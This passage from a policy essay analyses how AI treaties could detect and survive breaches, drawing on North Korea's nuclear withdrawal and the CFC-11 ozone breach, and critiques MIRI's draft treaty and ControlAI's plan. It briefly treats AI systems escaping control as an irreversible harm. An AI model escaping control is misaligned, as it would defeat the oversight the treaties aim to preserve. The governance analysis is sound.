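The other members never agreed on whether this was valid. The IAEA referred the matter to the Security Council in February, but the Council imposed no sanctions until 2006, the year North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon. North Korea had about 8,000 used fuel rods containing an estimated 25 to 30 kg of plutonium, at least three times what the IAEA calls a significant quantity. The agency estimates that a prepared state could turn such material into bomb parts in one to three months, so even three months' notice would have left little or no time to respond.

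The notice period should be longer than breakout time. A year would be enough for the invented agreement at the start, because a state that began a secret run with 100,000 chips on the day it gave notice would still be bound by the cap when it reached the danger line 289 days later. The other members would then be acting against a breach rather than a lawful national programme. If a state cancels a withdrawal and later decides to leave after all, it should have to serve the full notice period again.

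North Korea would probably have ignored a longer notice period, so members need a physical safeguard as well. The agreement could require a state to return or disable every chip it had acquired under the agreement before leaving, and any chips it held abroad would stay there until it did. The Security Council took a step toward this in 2009, when it affirmed that a state remains responsible for breaches it committed before leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and encouraged suppliers to require the return of nuclear equipment. Some states would refuse to join an agreement that was so hard to leave, but the other members could not safely let a state leave with a million unrestricted chips on 90 days' notice.

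### How the ozone regime absorbed a large breach

The best example of a regime surviving a serious breach is the Montreal Protocol's experience with CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam. Members had agreed to end production by 2010. Old foam would keep leaking the gas for decades, but the leaks should have shrunk each year.

*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) found that the concentration of CFC-11 in the air fell about half as fast after 2012 as before. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres also grew by 50%, which pointed to a new source in the north. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, autumn air with more CFC-11 now also contained more of other industrial chemicals that eastern Asia emits in large amounts.

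Emissions of CFC-11 had risen by an estimated 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%. Changes in the circulation of the upper atmosphere might account for up to half of this. Leaks from old products were an unlikely explanation, because the leakage rate would have had to double in 15 years. Someone was probably making CFC-11 again.

The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then bought and tested chemicals in China. Its investigators found 18 companies in ten provinces using CFC-11, according to the agency's *China's first prosecution for rogue ozone killer gases*. The group suspected that the companies used it to save money. China had tightened its building standards and begun to phase out a substitute for CFC-11, which made the legal chemicals more expensive. Most foam makers were small or medium-sized firms and hard to supervise.

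At a members' meeting in July 2018, Chinese delegates condemned the group's report as baseless. Their position changed over the next four months, according to Yang (2024) in *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements*. Chinese officials inspected 1,172 companies, found CFC-11 in products from ten of them and discovered two production sites. By November the government had acknowledged that its monitoring system was "extremely weak". It ran a second national campaign in the summer of 2019, with inspectors carrying portable detectors. Other members kept pressing China, and Japan warned that it might struggle to justify its payments to the fund that helps developing countries comply.

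Scientists meanwhile narrowed down the source. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) combined measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan with weather models to work out where the polluted air had come from. The researchers' account in Dialogue Earth, *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*, puts the increase at about 7,000 tonnes a year, mainly from Shandong, Hebei and nearby provinces.

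Emissions then fell quickly. *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021), a review for the treaty's members, estimates that global emissions dropped by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to roughly their earlier level. Eastern China accounted for about 60% of both the rise and the fall, though these estimates have wide margins of error.

The damage was small. Chipperfield and colleagues estimate total unexpected emissions of 120,000 to 440,000 tonnes, which would delay the ozone layer's recovery by 0.4 to 1.3 years globally and by 0.5 to 3.1 years over Antarctica. They also cite an earlier estimate that if emissions had stayed at their raised level, ozone-destroying chlorine would have taken about seven years longer to return to its 1980 level over the middle latitudes and 20 years longer over the poles.

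The inquiry never fully explained the extra emissions. The two production sites that officials reported in 2018 accounted for 29.9 tonnes, less than 0.5% of the extra gas that eastern China was emitting each year. Much of the world has no monitoring station downwind, so nobody could trace the rest of the global increase. The treaty's scientific panel concluded in its *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) that the evidence was too incomplete to show whether all the unexpected emissions had stopped.

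The regime could survive this breach because the harm grew slowly and roughly in proportion to the amount of gas. Each million tonnes delays global ozone recovery by about three years, so no single tonne is decisive. The evidence came from air that China did not control. Legal substitutes existed, and the Chinese government gained little from protecting small foam makers and had a good record to defend. Other members therefore had no need to restart their own production.

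None of this is certain with AI. A training run leaves no gas for foreign stations to measure, and the government itself may be cheating. The harm may be close to zero until a system crosses a dangerous level of ability, then become very large. The CFC-11 emissions rose in 2013, and scientists reported them in 2018, but they didn't fall until 2019, six years after the rise. In that time, the hidden chips in the invented agreement could complete seven training runs at the danger line, one after another.

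### Objections to tolerating breaches

Critics can object that a regime built to survive breaches will have more of them, because a state may think that one violation does no harm if everyone has planned for it. The economist Sam Peltzman similarly argued in 1975 that drivers with better safety equipment took more risks, which cancelled out the benefit. Later research generally found that seat-belt laws still save lives, but the increase in risk-taking could be larger among governments. If new barriers halve the chance that a breach ends in catastrophe but breaches more than double, the regime has become more dangerous.

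Members can reduce this risk by keeping penalties separate from barriers, so that a state is still penalized for trying to reach the danger line even if it fails. Good barriers also make cheating less attractive, because they lower its chance of success. In the earlier example of a breach with a lasting prize, the threat of ending cooperation deterred cheating only when the chance of success was below about 11%. Barriers that hold that chance to 2% would make the threat effective. The objection is more convincing for small breaches, such as undeclared chips, which members may stop punishing once they feel safe.

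**Irreversible breaches** are harder to handle, because a regime can recover from late reports but possibly not from the release of an engineered virus or an AI system that escapes control. Members should therefore tolerate only breaches that stop well short of the point of irreversible harm, and should put most of their barriers before that point. If a breach could reach it faster than anyone could respond, members would instead have to deny everyone the necessary inputs or rely on their defences.

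Acquiring knowledge is also irreversible. South Africa dismantled its six nuclear weapons around 1990, but its engineers still knew how to build them. It stayed disarmed partly because inspectors could account for its uranium. Controls on physical inputs can work in the same way for AI if a dangerous system needs thousands of chips, but they work badly if it can run on a few, because a finished model is easy to copy. CFC-11 poses a milder version of this problem, because foam made with the illegal gas is now in the walls of buildings and will leak for decades even if illegal production stops.

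Nobody has a good plan for recalling a copied model, so the regime has to rely on prevention. Developers would need to protect a model's weights as soon as training started to approach a dangerous level, and members would need to stop the run before it reached that level.

#### The danger of concentrated control

Gathering the world's advanced chips in monitored sites, with hardware that outsiders can disable, would also give the body controlling them extraordinary power. A government that captured that body could shut down a rival's economy, or keep its own chips running while everyone else's stopped. Baker and colleagues share this concern about verification tools that can also be used for enforcement. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action and limiting the system to large-scale computing.

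Shared control creates a different problem, since a member can protect a cheater by refusing to approve a shutdown. Suppose five governments each hold a key. In any dispute, each has a 5% chance of approving an abusive shutdown and a 10% chance of refusing to approve a justified one.

| Keys needed for a shutdown | Chance of an abusive shutdown | Chance that members fail to make a justified one |
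|---|---|---|
| One particular key | 5% | 10% |
| Any three of five | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| All five | Almost zero | 41% |

Requiring keys from three of five governments is better in both respects than relying on one government. But the calculation assumes that the five decide independently, and three close allies might act as one. The keys should therefore go to governments with different alliances, and no bloc should hold three.

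Aarne and Petrie's design also includes a baseline set of rules for the chips to fall back on, which would serve partly as a bill of rights. For example, hospitals and power grids could keep a minimum of computing that no vote could switch off. These protections reduce the danger of abuse but don't remove it. How much danger members should accept depends on how likely they think a catastrophe is without the controls, and people disagree widely about that.

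### Exercises and audits

Members can find out whether the barriers work by trying to defeat them. Some useful exercises would be:

- **Surprise shutdown.** The secretariat orders a working data centre to switch off its chips without warning, and measures how long this takes.
- **Mock expulsion.** Inspectors leave a site for a week. Members check whether the hardware restrictions hold and whether hosts abroad really cut the power to that state's chips.
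- **Mock theft.** Security researchers receive randomly chosen chips and a harmless model, and try to get the model out.
- **Sudden progress.** Members learn on a Monday that the computation needed for a dangerous system has fallen by two thirds, and have to agree on new limits by Friday.
- **Withdrawal.** A member pretends to give notice, and the others practise accounting for all of its chips.

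A few successful tests are weak evidence that a barrier is reliable. To be 95% confident that a barrier fails less than one time in ten, members would need 29 tests in a row without a failure. To show with the same confidence that a common cause defeats all the barriers less than 2% of the time, they would need 149 successful exercises in a row on the whole system, which would take about 37 years at four a year. Because members cannot rely on statistics alone, they should also investigate whether the cause of each failure could have disabled another barrier, and auditors should check which barriers depend on the same supplier, power source, software, staff or estimate.

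Auditors should also compare what members report with measurements that members do not control, as the atmospheric scientists did with CFC-11. These measurements need steady funding even when nothing seems wrong. In the 2022 ozone assessment, the treaty's scientific panel reported that emissions of HFC-23, an industrial by-product and powerful greenhouse gas, were as much as eight times larger than expected. It also warned that several satellite instruments that observe the ozone layer would be retired within a few years and that replacements were not assured.

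## A draft AI treaty checked step by step

The invented agreement is easy to analyse because it has fixed numbers and no politics. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in November 2025 is a harder test. It includes more kinds of measure than any of the other seven proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, with 26 of the 34 kinds they identified. No government has adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist.

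### What the draft requires

The draft bans artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Most of the working rules concern quantities:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 1e24 FLOP, or add more than 1e23 FLOP of training to an existing one.
- Anyone planning a run above 1e22 FLOP must show inspectors the code and data, then wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
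- Owners must keep any group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a monitored site.
- Governments must control or prohibit research that makes general AI more capable, cheaper to train or easier to train on scattered chips, and research into better AI chips.
- Members may answer a breach with sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyberattacks or military strikes on AI facilities.

An executive council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus, and a technical body would do the daily work. People could keep using today's models, although 50 to 100 of them took more computation to train than the cap allows. The technical body could allow larger training runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

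The draft covers some steps of enforcement much better than others:

| Step | What the draft provides | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Numerical limits on training and chips | Specified |
| Harm and time | A low cap, but no danger level or breakout time | Missing |
| Detecting chips | Registers, supply-chain tracking, inspectors and a schedule | Specified |
| Detecting research | A list of possible methods | Partly specified |
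| Finding | Short deadlines for the accused, none for the council | Partly specified |
| Response | A range of measures, with no timetable or clear standard of proof | Partly specified |
| Limiting a successful breach | Almost nothing once a dangerous system exists | Missing |
| Exit | A year's notice and the surrender of chips | Specified |

### Where the time margin comes from

One author has guessed that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would stay hidden. At 40% use, 10,000 chips would pass the 1e24 cap in just under three days, and 500,000 in 83 minutes. No council could meet that quickly, so the cap alone cannot provide the time margin.

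The margin has to come from the distance between the cap and the point at which a system becomes dangerous. The authors chose a low cap partly to leave such a buffer, but they do not estimate its size because nobody knows where the danger begins. The breakout time varies enormously with the assumption:

| If danger begins at | 10,000 hidden chips | 500,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1e25 FLOP | 29 days | 14 hours |
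| 1e26 FLOP | 289 days | 6 days |
| 1e27 FLOP | 7.9 years | 58 days |

The top row is probably too pessimistic for 2025 methods, since MIRI notes that developers had already trained about 30 models above 1e25 FLOP by then. But if the computation needed keeps falling threefold a year, a danger threshold that starts at 1e27 FLOP will fall almost to the middle row within two years.

The time margin therefore depends on two other parts of the draft, the search for hidden chips and the limits on research. The same author expects the hidden stock to shrink as chips wear out, but he knows of no good estimate of how long that takes. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could lower the thresholds immediately. This power is sensible, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it, so either the United States or China could restore the old thresholds by withholding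 consent.

The authors considered destroying the world's AI chips and closing the factories that make them. A country might then need a decade or more to rebuild, a far larger margin than anything in the draft provides. They decided against it because they think monitoring can work and existing AI is worth keeping.

### Finding chips and finding research

Under the plan for chips, members would start monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Authorities would compare owners' declarations with sales records, and inspectors would visit places with unusual power use, such as aluminium smelters. One suggestion for known sites is to use low-bandwidth cables between chips, because training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does.

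The draft still has gaps. It gives members 120 days to find and gather every cluster above 16 chips, but the authors' schedule allows about two years for the smallest ones, so many honest governments would be in breach on day 121. A cheat could also keep 10,000 chips in 625 separate groups of 16, none of which needs monitoring until someone connects them. And the draft gives foreign inspectors less access to sensitive sites such as military data centres, where a government would find it easiest to hide a forbidden project. The authors accept this because armed forces would otherwise refuse to take part.

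Research is much harder to police. One author, defending the draft against the charge that states would cheat, admits that the team has no good working definition of restricted research and has not settled on how to verify the limits. He also cites early evidence that about two thirds of recent innovations in AI methods needed less computing speed than 16 H100s provide, and that about two thirds used less than 1e22 FLOP in their experiments. Chip controls alone might therefore block only a third of such work.

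He replies that few people do the most important research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the leading systems. Inspectors could interview them, track where they work and place auditors in their companies. The author guesses that progress would fall to about a third of its present rate if the top 500 stopped working on frontier AI. The computation needed would then take three years, rather than one, to fall threefold.

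The draft also restricts runs above 1e22 FLOP to methods on an approved list, so someone with a secret improvement could not test it at scale on monitored chips without exposing it. A state with hidden chips could test it on those instead.

This defence assumes that people still do most AI research. That was a fair assumption when Scher and colleagues wrote the draft, but Anthropic now says Claude leads about a quarter of its own AI research. Watching 500 people achieves less if a data centre full of approved models can do their jobs. Scher and colleagues claim that the agreement would be technically sufficient "if implemented today". They kept that sentence in the version published in July 2026, though it was probably less true by then than when they first wrote it.

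### Who decides that a member has cheated

An accused state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the council then orders an inspection, the state has 24 hours to open the site. Until then, officials may search people and vehicles leaving it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by comparison, allows up to ten days for an explanation.

But the draft sets no deadline for the council, which acts only when all its members agree, including any member that is accused. The United States and China, which have most of the chips, could therefore each block an inspection on their own territory or a finding against themselves. The authors say they modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority objects.

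On a council of two, excluding the accused member from the vote would leave the accuser to decide alone. An independent panel, or a council with several more members, would work better.

Under the proposal, the United States and China would each run their own verification, using their own intelligence services, and the technical body would have to give both everything it learned. Both governments would probably insist on this anyway. It would let each reach its own conclusion, but if they disagreed, the other members would have no neutral finding to rely on, as in the dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile.

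### Whether the responses are credible

Any member with "credible evidence" of a forbidden project may act against it. Except in emergencies, the member must first try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It may then sabotage the project, seize chips or launch military strikes. The attacker must publish its reasons, name its targets and say what would make it stop. It may not use the attack to take territory or change a government. The council reviews each attack afterwards, but an attacker that sits on the council can veto any criticism.

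Members also promise not to retaliate against an attack that follows these rules. The United States would agree in advance to accept a Chinese strike on an illegal American data centre, and China would agree to the reverse. Neither government seems likely to keep the promise, and states outside the agreement would not have made it.

The draft treats any unauthorised AI development that exceeds the training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. The accuser therefore does not have to prove intent, which is useful when time is short. But this puts a university that carelessly uses 2e24 FLOP in a training run in the same category as a secret state project. The requirement that force be necessary and proportionate should protect the university, although a government looking for a pretext might read the rule differently.

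Scher and colleagues reply that frightened governments would use force whatever the treaty said, and that writing the threat down makes it clearer and lets members attach limits to it. That is a fair argument for including the limits, but it does not address the problem in Iran, where inspectors lost access after the bombing. Under the draft, an attack ends when the members verify that the danger has passed, so inspectors would need the cooperation of a country that members had just bombed.

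### After a successful breach or a withdrawal

In a year, 10,000 hidden chips could perform about 1.3e26 FLOP and 500,000 could perform about 6.3e27, or 126 and 6,300 times the cap of 1e24. The technical body would have little idea what a model trained with that much compute could do, because it would mostly be testing approved models below the cap. A cheat could also start from an existing model, since the developers of many powerful models have already published the weights. With 10,000 chips, it could exceed the limit on further training of one of these models in about seven hours.

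Some critics have suggested that the international authorities run a closely supervised project with as many chips as they think a cheat might have, to learn what the cheat could achieve. The author who discusses this idea is undecided, because the project would replace guesses with evidence but might also create the system that the treaty exists to prevent.

The draft includes very little on limiting the harm from a dangerous system that already exists. Members could attack the computers running it, but the draft has no plan for finding stolen or hidden copies. The authors doubt that defences would be enough, because attackers may move faster than defenders can repair hospitals, power grids and software. They may be right about superintelligence, but a breach could also produce a weaker system that good defences would contain. Their staged plan begins joint protection of critical infrastructure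 only after the treaty is in force, but it would be better to start earlier, since those defences need no treaty.

The rules on leaving are stronger. A state must give twelve months' notice and, during that time, hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. Members could still act against it after it left if it pursued superintelligence. This would close the gap that North Korea used, at least on paper. But the draft sets no deadline within the twelve months for giving up the chips, so a state could keep them until the end and then refuse. A member of the MIRI team has admitted having little confidence in the specific terms.

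### The main objections

The usual objection is that some government would sign the treaty and then run a covert project. One author replies that the methods would work if governments had the political will. Leaders who believed that superintelligence would kill everyone would accept intrusive inspections, spend billions on improving them, and threaten to destroy any AI infrastructure that its owner refused to open to inspectors.

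The reply does not cover a government that trusts its own engineers, and experts disagree widely about the danger. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of the researchers who answered put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or more. Most gave a lower figure, so a government could find plenty of qualified people to tell it its project was safe.

**States outside the agreement** are a separate problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Companies in those countries could profit from the delay, so they would lobby their governments to stay out. One critic has suggested that drug cartels might buy unwanted chips and hire unemployed researchers.

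The draft treaty would make membership valuable by reserving chips for members, who could keep running existing AI under supervision. It would bar almost all sales of chips and chip-making equipment to outsiders. Legal demand from members would also keep most chips from becoming cheap surplus for criminals. Abecassis, a co-author, compares the agreement to a defensive military alliance and cites former enemies that united against an urgent threat. Such alliances usually formed against a visible enemy, but this one would have to form before anyone had built the AI its members feared.

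Taiwan needs special treatment because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China would object to its joining as a state. The authors suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement. Taiwan doesn't belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts IAEA inspections through an agreement with the agency and the United States.

Finally, the treaty would **give up benefits**. The authors accept that a halt lasting perhaps decades would deprive the world of useful AI, hurt companies and financial markets, and end the American lead. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction outweighs all of this. But these losses should be weighed only against the part of the risk that the treaty would remove. If the risk is 10% and the treaty has a 50% chance of preventing the disaster, it removes five percentage points, minus any extra risk of war from enforcing it. Five points would still be an enormous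 gain. Someone who puts the original risk at 0.1% could reasonably decide that the treaty is more dangerous than the technology.

### A plan that relies on licences

*A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan from the campaign group ControlAI, would rely much more on national regulators. It would stop the most powerful models for 20 years and ban AI systems that improve other AI systems or can escape their controls. Independent agencies in each country would license large models. They could shut down training runs and, in extreme cases, dissolve companies.

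Koopmanschap and Barten list the plan's thresholds as 1e25 FLOP for a licence and 1e27 for a ban, the latter a thousand times MIRI's cap. Far fewer harmless projects would therefore need permission. The plan also limits computing speed to 1e19 FLOP per second, roughly that of 10,000 H100s. A cluster running at that limit would need more than three years to reach 1e27 FLOP. This provides a time margin that MIRI's cap does not, but only for clusters that regulators know about, so it doesn't address hidden chips.

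In a published exercise, one critic looked for ways the plan might fail in China. Regulators there answer to the government and the Communist Party, so they might overlook a breach by a favoured company. Local officials might protect a laboratory that brings in investment, much as officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported pollution and disabled air monitors in the 2010s. A company might train several models below the licensing threshold and then merge them. Once China could make enough of its own advanced chips, it would have less to lose by leaving the treaty.

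These failures are imagined, and the critic adds that the United States may currently be the bigger obstacle to an agreement. Regulators protect important companies in other countries too, as the Boeing 737 MAX showed. The suggested remedies are still sensible. They include central inspection teams that bypass local officials, which eventually improved the pollution data, and international checks like those on China's civil nuclear industry.

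MIRI's draft is less exposed to this problem at large data centres, because foreign inspectors would work inside them. But it relies on each government to find small clusters on its own territory, and on a national agency to track researchers and punish those who break the rules. A government that wanted to protect a favoured laboratory could interfere with the search or the agency.
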